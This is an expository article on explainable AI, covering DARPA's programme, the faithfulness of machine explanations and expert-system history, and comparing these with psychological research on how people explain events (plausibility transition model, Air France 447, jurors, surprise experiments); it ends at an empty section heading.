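# Explainable AI's premise that systems can generate and present explanations, compared with how people explain events

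## What does explainable AI assume about explanation?

Explainable AI (XAI) consists of research and tools meant to make the workings or outputs of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. The field exists because most current systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A deep neural network, for instance, combines thousands or millions of variables, and most of the intermediate values it computes have no label that a person could interpret. Experts can build and understand the learning algorithms, as Miller notes in *Explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), but they often cannot tell why a trained system made a particular decision.

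Suppose a hospital uses a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, to read chest scans. The classifier labels one scan "probably cancerous" and displays a heat map beside the label. The heat map is a copy of the scan with the part of the left lung that most influenced the result coloured red. It is one kind of machine-generated explanation, which is any text, image or table a system produces to account for its output. It is also a local explanation, because it concerns only this scan. A global explanation would describe how the classifier works in general, including the kinds of scan on which it tends to fail.

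The radiologist at the screen now knows what the classifier concluded and which part of the image mattered. This may not give the radiologist a better mental model of the classifier, a personal picture of how it works that helps predict when it will be wrong. It also may not lead to a better decision for the patient. Much of explainable AI has rested on the premise that both will follow once the system generates and presents an explanation.

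### What a system can show

Heat maps are a type of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes a common way to make one. A program blanks out one region of the image at a time and reruns the classifier. If the result changes substantially, the region counts as critical. The same method works on text. Miller imagines a company checking a tool that screens job applications. A program makes 100 copies of one CV, changing only the name of the university. If all 100 reach the shortlist, the university did not matter for that applicant.

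Counterfactual explanations show a similar input that would have received a different output. In Miller's story, the tool turns down a woman with three years' experience in a similar job. The counterfactual program then produces a nearly identical CV that passes, with chess instead of gymnastics as her hobby and without her volunteering for women's technology groups.

Explanations by example present other cases, such as earlier scans that the classifier treated in the same way. Their value depends on which cases are chosen, and Mueller and colleagues warn that randomly chosen examples may not help at all. Written explanations state reasons in sentences. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

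Most recent work has produced local explanations, and there is some evidence that the choice between local and global explanations matters. Mueller and colleagues report a 2020 study by their co-author Lamia Alam in which local justifications raised people's immediate satisfaction with a simulated system's decisions, whereas global explanations affected their final judgements of how well they understood it. In practice the two kinds overlap. A person explaining how a machine works in general usually gives an example, and an explanation of one decision tends to imply some general rule.

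### The DARPA model

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave the field a major push. It called for proposals in August 2016, started its Explainable AI programme in May 2017 and ended it in 2021. The programme's aim, as stated in the call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), was to "enable end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of systems. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, centred on the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology.

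David Gunning, the programme's manager, presented the idea to prospective bidders with two diagrams in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). In the first, a user receives a decision from a learned system and has six questions about it, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" In the second, an explainable model and an "explanation interface" stand between the training data and the user, and the six questions have become statements such as "I understand why", "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you". The second diagram does not show the user doing anything to get from the questions to the answers.

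Gunning planned two types of trial. In one, an intelligence analyst would receive items that a system had flagged in a large collection of images and video, along with its reasons, and would choose which to pursue. In the other, an operator would read an autonomous drone's account of a past mission and decide which future tasks to delegate to it. Both trials follow the same sequence in the slides: the system makes a recommendation, it provides an explanation that justifies the recommendation, and the user decides based on the explanation.

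In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the psychology team (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) turned this sequence into a process model. They hypothesized that good and satisfying explanations give users a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. An evaluator can then measure how good and satisfying the explanations are, the user's mental model, trust, and performance.

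- Goodness: does the explanation meet general criteria such as clarity and precision? Judges who did not build the system answer from a checklist, without reference to any particular user.
- Satisfaction: do users feel that they understand? They rate the explanation after working with the system.
- Understanding: do they in fact understand? One test asks them to predict what the system will do in a new case.
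- Performance: do the user and the system together do the task better?

Gunning and Aha list appropriate trust and reliance as a fifth.

Separating satisfaction from understanding was sensible, because people can be content with an explanation and still be wrong about the machine. The instruments were new, however. To check that their satisfaction scale could distinguish good explanations from bad, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate expert explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation against deliberately poor ones. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the poor ones 30. The gap was wide, but with so few raters it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

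The design of the trials also involved an assumption about when users want explanations. Gunning and Aha describe a comparison between systems that gave no explanation and systems that explained every recommendation, decision and action. This comparison can show whether constant explanation helps on average, but not whether users wanted each explanation when they got it.

### Four claims inside the premise

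The premise looks like a single idea, but it joins four claims that can fail separately:

1. An explanation is a thing, such as a text or an image, that one party can hand over to another.
2. A system can produce an explanation that is true to its own workings.
3. Users who see the explanation will attend to it and understand it.
4. Their decisions will then improve.

Claim 1 is easy to miss because it is built into the way engineers talk about "generating", "delivering" and "providing" explanations. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) find it in most published taxonomies, which treat being an explanation as a property of the text or picture itself. The 2018 metrics paper had already taken the opposite view, that whether something explains depends on what a person needs, already knows and is trying to do. For example, a red patch on a lung scan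 may settle a question for a radiologist who had overlooked that region but explain nothing to a patient.

Claim 2 concerns faithfulness. A faithful explanation reports what produced the output, and several standard techniques do not guarantee that. "Model induction", one of DARPA's three technical strategies, experiments with a system's inputs without looking inside it, then fits a simpler model that approximates its behaviour. The simpler model may match the outputs while computing them quite differently. Gunning and Aha also mention training a second network to write explanations, much as image-captioning programs write captions, without identifying the features that the original network used. In Miller's example, an online shop tells a customer that it recommends a book because buyers of a similar title also bought it. This may be true of the buyers, while the real reason for the recommendation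 is that the warehouse has too many copies. Warwick Business School cautions that when a language model writes out its reasons, they may have no reliable relationship to the computation behind its original answer.

Mueller and colleagues criticized claim 3 in 2021. They wrote that most proposed systems deliver a generic explanation to the user, and it is "simply assumed" that this makes the system explainable. They worried that more explanatory material might raise trust without adding understanding, because people commonly overrate their grasp of complex systems, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

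DARPA itself treated claim 4, about better decisions, as an open question. Gunning wrote in his slides that explanations may contribute "positively or negatively" to a user's performance, and the evaluation plan included baseline systems without explanations to find out which.

Success on one of these claims is little evidence of success on the others. A radiologist might understand a heat map perfectly and still go wrong because the map misrepresents the classifier. A faithful map might change nothing because the radiologist had already examined that region, and an unfaithful one might even help by prompting a second look at the scan. Of the four measurements, satisfaction and understanding bear on claim 3 and performance bears on claim 4, but none measures faithfulness directly. Some lists of what makes an explanation good include fidelity, and users may rate an explanation's accuracy,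 but neither a judge with a checklist nor a user can establish from the explanation alone what the system computed.

### Who holds the premise

Critics of explainable AI have stated its premise more plainly than its adherents have. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) described the premise as the idea that a system "would generate explanations and present them to the user". They contrasted this with psychological research in which people explain a surprising event by building their own causal story and testing it. In *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads*, Hoffman, Miller and Clancey (2022) added a further step, in which understanding leads to better performance, and called the whole "a limited model". A year later, Hoffman and colleagues called it "spoon feeding".

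These sources share many authors, several of whom belonged to DARPA's psychology team. Gunning and Aha credit that team with the process model, so the 2023 critique is partly a critique of its authors' own diagram. Hoffman and colleagues also concede that the diagram was a plan for what to measure and when, which makes it weak evidence of what a whole field believes about the mind. Gunning's before-and-after slides are better evidence, since they show what the funder asked engineers to build. Some support also comes from outside the group. In *Explainable AI in Practice*, Partnership on AI observes that people often tout explainable AI as the way to open the "black box", and reports from its own research that current techniques do not yet let practitioners provide meaningful explanations.

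Not everyone in the programme followed the premise. The Raytheon BBN team designed an interface that let users examine the evidence behind an answer in increasing detail, and a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, planned for explanation through dialogue. By 2023, Hoffman and colleagues thought that researchers were moving away from the early assumptions. The premise is perhaps best understood as a default that development teams follow when nobody has asked what the user will do with the explanation.

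Miller, who argues for explainable AI, writes that current research constructs programs that give explanations instead of asking people to construct their own. Yet he defines an explainable decision as one for which a person should be able to construct an explanation, and his story about the job applications fits that definition. The company's staff first see gymnastics counted against a male applicant and dismiss it as an anomaly. They become suspicious when they see it again on the rejected woman's CV, next to her women's groups. They run the counterfactual program to check, then another program that guesses an applicant's gender from a CV, and only then conclude that the tool discriminates. The staff construct this explanation themselves, using evidence from several outputs.

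### What the builders of expert systems had learned

Expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, were already expected to explain themselves in the 1970s and 1980s. Clancey (2019), who worked on one called MYCIN, recalls that their builders treated this ability as an obvious design requirement. MYCIN advised physicians on infections and could explain how it had reached a conclusion, why it was requesting a particular piece of patient data and why it had not asked about something else. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of physicians in which the ability to explain decisions came first among fifteen desirable abilities for such programs, while never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth.

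Early explanations were mostly the program's rules translated into English. One of MYCIN's rules held that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. The program could display the rule, but it had no representation of why living there should matter. Johanna Moore and William Swartout called the belief that restating rules is enough the "recap as explanation" myth. By 1988 they were describing explanation as a structured interaction in which a system must be able to try again when its first answer fails and must interpret follow-up questions in light of the conversation so far. Poor explanations were only one reason such systems failed to catch on. Mueller and colleagues note that in MYCIN's day clinics had no computer terminals, staff had to type in all patient data by hand, and a consultation took twenty minutes.

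A generation before the XAI programme, DARPA funded a project to improve the explanations that expert systems give. In its final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris criticises "one-shot" explanations, which come in a single form, so a user who does not understand has no other explanation to turn to. To address this, the project recorded the reasoning behind a system's design as well as its rules. Its demonstration program advised programmers on their code. When it recommended replacing one command with another, it could explain that the new command is more general, which makes the code easier to maintain. A conventional system would have stored only the instruction to make the replacement. Paris admits that some programmers would dispute that advice, but argues that the rationale matters most in such cases because it lets them see what they are disagreeing with.

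Builders of intelligent tutoring systems went further, because a tutor has to know what the student thinks. GUIDON, which taught from MYCIN's rules, inferred which rules a student was failing to consider from the student's requests for data and stated hypotheses. Mueller and colleagues cite a 1995 test of SHERLOCK, a tutor of the same general kind that trained technicians to find faults in electronic circuits. After about 25 hours of using it, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed technicians with ten years or more. The evaluator credited realistic scenarios and learning by doing, so the result supports the teaching method as a whole but cannot show what the explanations contributed on their own.

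Researchers lost sight of this work for several reasons. Expert systems lost favour, and from the early 1990s to the early 2010s there was little research on explanation, a period that Mueller and colleagues call the "Explainability Winter". When interest returned, the systems had changed. A rule-based program had rules it could display, but a neural network has none, so producing even the sort of recap that earlier researchers had found inadequate became a hard technical problem. Many researchers were also writing for other researchers, who wanted to inspect their networks and had little need of a tutor. Gunning and Aha did note the earlier finding that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. But when a prospective bidder asked how much the users in DARPA's trials would know, the agency replied in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked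 Questions* (2016) that they would be experts in their own field and not in AI. It added that explanations should let users interact and drill down, and that there was no need to tailor an explanation to the user's expertise.

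## How do people explain a complex event to themselves?

"Explanation" can refer to a product or a process. *Explanation and Abductive Inference* (Lombrozo, 2012) describes the product as a statement or judgment that answers a request for an explanation. The process is the mental activity of trying to reach one, which may fail. Claim 1 of the premise, that one party can give an explanation to another, makes sense only for products. The psychology of the process concerns what a person does between being surprised by an event and feeling that it makes sense.

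One account of that process, the plausibility transition model, came out of DARPA-funded research on explainable AI. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions in real settings instead of laboratories, developed it with three colleagues. Two of them, Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller, belonged to DARPA's psychology team. The group called an early version, from 2019, the Plausibility Cycle.

### The plausibility transition model

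Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *The Plausibility Transition Model for Sensemaking*, start from the idea that people explain an event by building a story about how it happened. They concede that this idea is banal, and focus on how people build the story and, above all, how they judge its plausibility.

Suppose a woman comes home and finds a pool of water on her kitchen floor. The water is the trigger for an explanation. Most triggers are surprises, though a person may also start explaining because they notice they don't understand something, such as how a dishwasher works. The trigger brings possible causes to mind. People differ in the stock of causes they can draw on, or causal repertoire, so a plumber will think of valves and seals that would not occur to the woman. For accidents, the repertoire usually includes events, decisions, physical forces, missing or wrong data, and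 mistaken beliefs. The causes she considers and the clues she notices are "leverage points" from which she can start a story. If she suspects the dishwasher, she looks at its hose, and if the hose is damp, she thinks of further causes.

She then works out a chain of states, from an initial state to the one that surprised her. The hose cracks, water leaks out while the machine runs, and the water spreads across the floor. At each transition she judges whether the known causes are enough to produce the next state. Klein and colleagues hypothesize that people make this judgment by mental simulation, in which they imagine the transition and notice how smoothly it runs. In one of their examples, an operator at a petrochemical plant imagines being a molecule of ethane in a distillation tower, feeling the heat and pressure and wondering how quickly it will rise.

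Now she remembers that nobody has used the dishwasher for two days. The step from a cracked hose to a leak no longer runs smoothly. This is a plausibility gap, and she feels it as a strain. She has four ways to reduce it:

- gather more information, by feeling along the hose for the leak;
- question the awkward fact, since someone may have run the machine that morning;
- make an assumption, such as a leak so slow that the pool took two days to form;
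- expand the story, by adding that the supply hose is under pressure even when the machine is off.

She must also find the repair plausible. One assumption may be easy to accept, but if her diagnosis is wrong, more anomalies will arrive and each will need explaining away. The water turns out to be warm, and then she sees that the ceiling is damp. Eventually the strain becomes too great, and she gives up the story or takes seriously an alternative she had dismissed, such as a burst heating pipe upstairs. Klein and colleagues call this reversal "snap-back", a term they take from earlier work by Marvin Cohen and others.

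People stop looking for an explanation when their story is plausible enough and resolves whatever prompted the search. The search has no other natural end, because every cause has causes of its own. Some psychologists fault people for settling for a shallow understanding, but Klein and colleagues answer that everyone has to stop somewhere. One of their cases is Malcolm Gladwell's 2014 article on the Branch Davidians, the religious group led by David Koresh at Waco, Texas. The group's behaviour looks irrational at the start of the article but makes sense by the end, so a reader has no further reason to ask about it.

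The model builds on the Data/Frame model of sensemaking, which Klein and others published in 2006 and 2007. A frame is a provisional account that organizes what a person knows, such as "the dishwasher has leaked". Hoffman and colleagues describe a closed loop in which the data suggest a frame and the frame determines what counts as further data. A person can elaborate a frame by fitting more data into it, question it when something does not fit, or look for a new one. The newer model covers only causal stories, while a frame can also be something like a map. The newer model is also more specific about where doubt arises, placing it at a particular transition in the chain.

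### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It had stalled, meaning its wings had stopped producing enough lift to keep it in the air. The stall was surprising because the aircraft had automatic safeguards against stalling and its manufacturer had led crews to believe a stall was impossible.

Klein and colleagues use the crash to illustrate their model. In their account, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the safeguards stopped working too. The pilot flying, the most junior member of the crew, climbed steeply and lost speed. A stall warning sounded, but he kept climbing, and eventually the warning stopped. The more experienced first officer then seems to have taken over and lowered the nose to regain speed. The warning came back on. The pilots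 were still trying to work out what was happening when the aircraft stalled and fell.

Someone who hears this sequence for the first time will find several of the transitions hard to believe.

| Transition | Plausibility gap | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot loses his airspeed readings and climbs steeply. | A steep climb costs speed and risks a stall. | He believed the aircraft could not stall and did not know that the safeguards were off. |
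| The stall warning sounds and he keeps climbing. | Pilots should act on a stall warning. | The warning confused him, because he thought a stall was impossible. |
| The aircraft slows further and the warning stops. | The danger was growing. | The warning cut out at very low speeds, presumably so that it would not sound on the ground. |
| The first officer lowers the nose, but the crew do not recover. | Lowering the nose is the right response. | The extra speed brought the warning back, so the right action seemed to be the wrong one. |

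The story resolves the original surprise with the insight that a warning meant to prevent a stall helped to cause one. It depends heavily on an assumption about what the junior pilot believed, which Klein and colleagues base on conversations with the researcher Nadine Sarter and on the French investigators' 2012 report. They acknowledge in a footnote that other writers have pointed to inadequate training instead. Poor training might fill the first two gaps equally well, but a reader who has accepted the story about false confidence feels little need to compare the two explanations.

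The pilots were also trying to explain events, with far less time. They faced a warning that stopped as the danger grew and sounded when they did the right thing. Klein and colleagues remark that nobody had imagined a jetliner flying so slowly. If so, the crew probably didn't know of the cause that would have explained the silence, and they could not have found an explanation that worked among the causes they did know, however hard they tried.

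### When the most plausible story is false

In 1988 the US Navy ship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Before the attack, the captain was weighing two stories about the approaching aircraft, that it was a commercial flight or that it was a military plane preparing to attack his ship. Some of the data conflicted with each story. According to Klein and colleagues, who draw on Klein's 1998 book *Sources of Power*, the captain found the data that conflicted with the airliner story harder to explain away, so he rejected that story.

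He did what the model describes and reached a false conclusion. Strain depends on the information a person has and the causes they can imagine. If some of the information is wrong, or an important cause does not come to mind, the true story can be harder to believe than a false one. The organizational theorist Karl Weick had already argued in 1995 that plausibility drives sensemaking more than accuracy does, and the same is true in the plausibility transition model. It describes how people become satisfied with an explanation, whether or not the explanation is true. Users can likewise be satisfied with a machine-generated explanation that is not faithful.

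### Peirce's abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the name abduction to forming and judging hypotheses that would explain a surprising observation. Later philosophers and computer scientists have often reduced it to a single step of argument. A version by John and Susan Josephson has three premises and a conclusion:

- D is a collection of facts.
- Hypothesis H would explain D if it were true.
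- No other hypothesis explains D as well as H does.
- Therefore, H is probably true.

Gilbert Harman called this kind of argument "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, as Lombrozo (2016) recounts in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*. Hoffman and colleagues argue that Peirce himself had something longer in mind, an exploration that takes time and often needs tools such as diagrams. They reconstruct it in five stages:

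1. A person observes something surprising or interesting. It is complex, and the person does not understand how it works.
2. The person generates one or more possible explanations, using knowledge that goes beyond the facts at hand.
3. The person judges how plausible each candidate is. This may involve probabilities or strict logic, but it need not.
4. The person usually comes to prefer one candidate.
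5. The person extends the preferred explanation to further cases and remains ready to drop it if later evidence contradicts it.

The one-step schema covers only the middle of this process. It starts with H and its rivals already available, so it leaves out how anyone thought of them. It ends with a conclusion, so it does not require anyone to look for more evidence. The captain of the Vincennes could have followed the schema perfectly, because the attack hypothesis seemed to him to explain the facts better than its rival. He needed another round of inquiry, but may not have had time for one.

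The reconstruction is partly interpretation, because Hoffman and colleagues assembled the stages from remarks Peirce made in different writings over several decades, and not all of his remarks fit. For example, he wrote that a hypothesis comes "like a flash", which does not sound like a patient comparison of candidates. Hoffman and colleagues treat such flashes as an extreme case and compare them to an expert recognizing a familiar situation and immediately knowing what to do. They also note that Peirce's stages run in a line, whereas the Data/Frame model is a loop.

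### Why finding the best explanation is so hard

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that people find the best explanation of a complex event. *The Computational Complexity of Abduction* (Bylander, Allemang and colleagues, 1991) examines how much computation finding the best explanation requires. Each problem it considers has a set of data to explain and a set of hypotheses that could each account for some of the data. The best explanation is the most plausible combination of hypotheses that accounts for all the data.

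With n hypotheses there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Ten possible faults in a machine give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give about a billion. A clever method can sometimes find the best combination without checking them all, but finding the best explanation is NP-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

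A later chapter of the same title identifies three main sources of the difficulty. Some hypotheses are incompatible, so accepting one rules out others. Some cancel each other's effects, as when one illness raises a patient's blood pressure and another lowers it. Searching for the most plausible combination, rather than just an adequate one, also takes a lot of computation. A restricted class of abduction problems avoids these difficulties and is tractable. The general problem remains difficult, and *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (2025) still describes abduction as intractable by the classical standard and explores faster ways to solve it.

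Even if people need only a good enough explanation rather than the best one, that lower standard does not by itself make the search tractable, according to Kwisthout's *Most Probable Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (2011). A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, together with the probabilities that link them. Finding even a good enough explanation in such a network is intractable in general, for any reasonable definition of "good enough". Restricting the network's structure sometimes helps, for instance when the variables fall into small clusters with few links between them.

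This may be partly why stories are useful. A single chain of causes is about the simplest structure a network can have, and someone who considers only short chains, built from a small set of familiar causes, has a much easier search. But the true explanation may not be a chain, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that stories can miss explanations in which several causes intersect. The link between stories and tractability is also a conjecture, since neither Klein and colleagues nor Kwisthout tested it on people.

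### How strong is the evidence for the model?

The plausibility transition model is based on 23 written accounts of people explaining something. Klein and colleagues selected them from an earlier collection of 73 because they described someone's reasoning in more detail and came from more reliable sources. It was a convenience sample, meaning the researchers used cases they happened to find instead of sampling systematically. Besides Air France 447 and the Vincennes, the cases include the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty and an account of how the Go-playing program AlphaGo works.

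Klein reviewed the cases alone. He tried to imagine being the protagonist, with only the information available at the time, and then formulated a general model. No second person reviewed the cases, so it is unknown whether someone else would have found the same steps. Klein had also helped create the Data/Frame model, which explicitly influenced the new one. The researchers did not set aside any cases to test the finished model.

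The choice of material is a further problem. The accounts came from books, magazines, newspapers and social media, and their authors were trying to make events intelligible to readers. Writers of such pieces often open with a puzzle, lay out a causal sequence and finish with an insight. Finding this pattern in their work is weak evidence that people's private reasoning follows it. Klein and colleagues do describe the study as an initial exploration, and they offer three predictions that others could test:

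- Plausibility judgments will vary with individual traits, including curiosity, tolerance of uncertainty and the need for closure.
- People's efforts to close a gap will stop abruptly, when the steps of the story click into place, instead of gradually tailing off.
- The gaps that people detect will correspond more closely to transitions in a story than to probabilities or logical arguments.

The prediction about traits would do little to distinguish this model from rival ones, because almost any theory of reasoning allows for individual differences. The other two predictions are more informative because they could easily be wrong. For example, a researcher could let people ask questions about an accident and record whether the questions stop suddenly or gradually become less frequent. Much of the controlled evidence relevant to the model comes from psychologists testing other theories, and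 it concerns separate parts of the process.

### Jurors and the order of evidence

A trial is a good setting for studying stories because jurors receive evidence in pieces and must decide what happened. In a study published in 1988, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence from a murder trial in different orders. "Story order" followed the sequence of the events described, while "witness order" followed the sequence of testimony, as in a real trial.

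When the prosecution's evidence came in story order and the defence's in witness order, 78 per cent of the jurors found the defendant guilty of murder. When the researchers reversed the arrangement, only 31 per cent did. The order made one side's story easier to put together, and jurors tended to believe that side, even though the order carried no information about what the defendant had done.

This strongly supports the idea that how easily people can build a story influences whether they believe it. It does not show that jurors checked their stories one transition at a time. What makes a story easy to build can also have nothing to do with whether it is true.

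### Surprise as difficulty of explaining

Foster and Keane (2015) propose in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* that the feeling of surprise is an estimate of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. In eight experiments, students at University College Dublin read very short stories with unexpected endings. In most of the experiments, they rated how surprising each ending was, from 1 to 7. In one story, Rebecca goes for a swim at the beach and then notices that her skin has turned red, or, in another version, turquoise. Most people have a ready explanation for red skin but not for turquoise. Across nine such stories, the endings that were easier to explain were rated 3.9 on average, and the harder ones 5.7.

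That difference could simply reflect probability, since turquoise skin is much rarer than sunburn. Other comparisons kept the events the same and varied how much explaining students had to do. Students who wrote down an explanation before rating an ending found it less surprising than students who answered comprehension questions about the same story (4.4 against 5.3). In another experiment, students had to give either one or three explanations for each ending. For the endings that were easier to explain, requiring three raised the average surprise rating from 3.2 to 3.8.

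A single word could change how surprising people found an event. In one story, Gary is on holiday in a French village when he sees his next-door neighbour walk by. Before reading this ending, some readers saw the word "copycat", a hint that the neighbour had copied Gary's plans, while others saw "circus", an unhelpful word. Across the easier endings, surprise averaged 3.2 with helpful words and 4.5 with unhelpful ones. When a different group of 32 students estimated how probable the endings were, the words made no overall difference to their estimates.

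These results suggest that ease of explaining has its own effect, which fits the prediction that plausibility gaps do not simply track probabilities. Probability is still relevant, however. Foster and Keane report an earlier study by Maguire and others in which people found outcomes more surprising when they judged them less probable, with a correlation of −0.52.

The experiments also complicate the first step of the plausibility transition model, in which surprise sets off the search for an explanation. In Foster and Keane's account, the amount of surprise depends on how difficult the search is. Both may be right if an initial shock starts the search and its difficulty determines how much surprise remains. The experiments could not examine that shock because the students were judging events that happened to characters in a story and, as the researchers accept, were unlikely to have felt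 shocked themselves.

Another experiment is relevant to systems that supply explanations. Forty students read stories, such as one in which Louise goes shopping and finds she has lost her wallet. Half also received a partial explanation, in this case that her handbag was open. Partial explanations lowered the average surprise rating from 4.4 to 2.9. When the students then listed as many explanations as they could, those who had received partial explanations averaged 1.6 per story, while the others averaged 2.2.

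This comparison is slightly uneven, because the students with partial explanations had to list alternatives to them. But the answers also differed in content. Of the students who knew nothing about the handbag, 35 per cent suggested that Louise had dropped the wallet before putting it away. None of the students who knew that the bag was open suggested this, although an open bag does not rule it out. The partial explanation made the event less surprising and also kept students from thinking of another possible explanation.

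### Explaining a contradiction away

Experiments suggest that when people learn something that contradicts their beliefs, they are more interested in explaining how the contradiction arose than in restoring consistency by changing their beliefs as little as possible. Some logicians and psychologists have considered this minimal change the rational response.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, gave 62 people nine contradictions to explain. In one type of problem, participants were told that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and that a particular person is worried but can concentrate. They could resolve this by denying that the person is worried, but most qualified the general rule instead, for instance by suggesting that some people have good ways of coping. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83 per cent changed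 a rule and 17 per cent changed a fact. The researchers count changing a rule as the larger revision, because a rule supports conclusions about many cases.

In a follow-up, 60 people received explanations from the first group and described how they would revise their beliefs. Of these revisions, 86 per cent were again non-minimal. A third experiment, also with 60 people, replaced the general rules with several specific statements. Participants made between two and three changes on average where one would have been enough.

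The design made some of these results more likely. Participants were supposed to accept the new information, so they could not easily question the awkward data, which is one of the tactics in Klein's model. The explanations in the follow-up all described exceptions to a rule, and participants learned that these explanations came from a trustworthy source, which would encourage them to change the rule. The first experiment is therefore the best evidence that people fill a gap by adding a cause, although even there the researchers had asked for explanations.

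Explaining an inconsistency can also make it harder to detect afterwards, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) report from five studies in *Hidden Conflicts*. A summary of this line of research, *Explanatory Reasoning*, concludes that "to explain an inconsistency is often to explain it away". The explanation only has to be plausible, not true, to have this effect.

This is a problem for the more hopeful part of the plausibility transition model, which holds that a person with a wrong story will meet more and more anomalies until the strain forces them to abandon it. If each anomaly becomes harder to notice once the person has explained it, the strain may never build up, and a bad story could survive for a long time, especially if the person is good at thinking of explanations.

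Added detail can make a story more convincing when it should make it less convincing. In two experiments, Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) asked people to evaluate explanations for inconsistencies. Participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. If a car will not start, the equivalent mistake would be to think it more likely that someone left the lights on and the battery is flat than that someone left the lights on. The longer version cannot be more likely, because the lights were left on in every case where both are true. But it is a better story because it includes the flat battery, which links the lights to the car not starting.

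People also prefer simple explanations, and this preference can outweigh the evidence. Lombrozo describes experiments in which participants chose between one disease that would explain all of a patient's symptoms and a pair of diseases that would explain them equally well. Although participants had information about how common each disease was, most did not choose the pair until it was ten times as likely as the single disease. When researchers stated the probability of each explanation outright, people chose the more likely one, so the preference seems to matter mainly when the probabilities are uncertain.

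The participants who chose the simple explanation when it was unlikely to be true also tended to overestimate how often they had seen the disease it involved earlier in the experiment, so they remembered the evidence as supporting their explanation more strongly than it did. The error was larger when they had chosen their explanation before recalling the frequencies.

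## How do people explain complex systems to one another?

The woman with water on her kitchen floor only had to explain it to herself. If she calls a plumber, he also has to find the cause, but he must work out what she already knows, what puzzles her and whether his explanation has helped. *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things* (Klein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) examined 73 cases of explaining. The researchers used existing records instead of staging explanations in a laboratory, and focused mainly on explanations of complex systems and technologies.

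The cases yielded two models, one of local and one of global explaining. A driver who asks why a navigation app left the motorway wants a local explanation, while one who asks how the app chooses routes wants a global one. The first driver expected the app to do something else, so the explainer can look for the mistaken or missing belief behind that expectation. The second driver's question offers no such clue, so the explainer has to decide where to begin and how much detail to give.

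Klein and colleagues argue that explaining is more than offering a statement, which conflicts with claim 1 of the premise. The explainer must consider the learner's perspective and knowledge and determine whether the learner is satisfied. Satisfaction is a natural signal to stop, but a risky one, because learners can be satisfied without understanding. The study also revealed several mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what makes an explanation encourage learning.

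Archival cases can show what explainers sometimes do, but not how often they do it or whether it helps. Clumsy and abandoned explanations are probably rare in these records, because someone has to think an explanation worth recording. Researchers who work from records also cannot test the learners afterwards. The convenience sample behind the plausibility transition model came from this same collection.

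### Why this and not that?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation and picks out findings that Miller thought most AI researchers did not know. One is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why event P happened instead of some other event Q, which Miller calls the foil. The person asking often leaves the foil unstated, so the explainer has to discover it.

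Suppose Maya asks her colleague Tom why her navigation app took her through a village that morning. "There was a crash on the motorway," he says. "I heard about it on the radio," she replies, "but the ring road would have been quicker." Tom asks whether she has told the app to avoid tolls. She has, and she learns that the ring road started charging a toll last month.

Tom's first answer was true, and it would have satisfied a driver who expected to take the motorway. Tom found out that Maya's foil was the ring road only because she rejected his answer. The app chose the village over the motorway because of the crash, and over the ring road because of the toll.

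To explain why P happened and not Q, a machine must also explain why Q did not happen, which is hard. In *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of explanation in expert systems, Gilbert (1989) points out that a system's record of its reasoning lists only the rules it applied. Listing the rules that failed would not solve the problem, because there is an indefinite number of reasons why something did not happen, and most of them would strike a user as irrelevant. For example, one reason a navigation app did not choose the ring road is that nobody programmed it to always choose ring roads. A person explaining the route would not think to mention this, but a program needs some criterion of relevance to leave it out.

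Miller also finds that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and explainers pick one or two causes from what may be an infinite number. Maya's route depended on satellites, an accurate map and the village having a road, but Tom mentions none of these. Comparing the route with its foil rules out many causes, because a cause that both routes share cannot explain why the app chose one of them. Cognitive biases also influence the choice. Tom may think of tolls first because he had to pay an unexpected one last week, and if he is wrong, Maya may never hear the true cause.

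Causes generally work better in explanations than probabilities do. If Tom had told Maya that the app sends most drivers through the village at that hour, she would still have wanted to know why. Miller writes that a statistical generalization is unsatisfying without a causal explanation of the generalization itself.

His review concentrates on explanations of particular facts, so it is a better guide to local explanations than to global ones. Someone who asks how a navigation app works may have no foil in mind.

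### Choosing what to say

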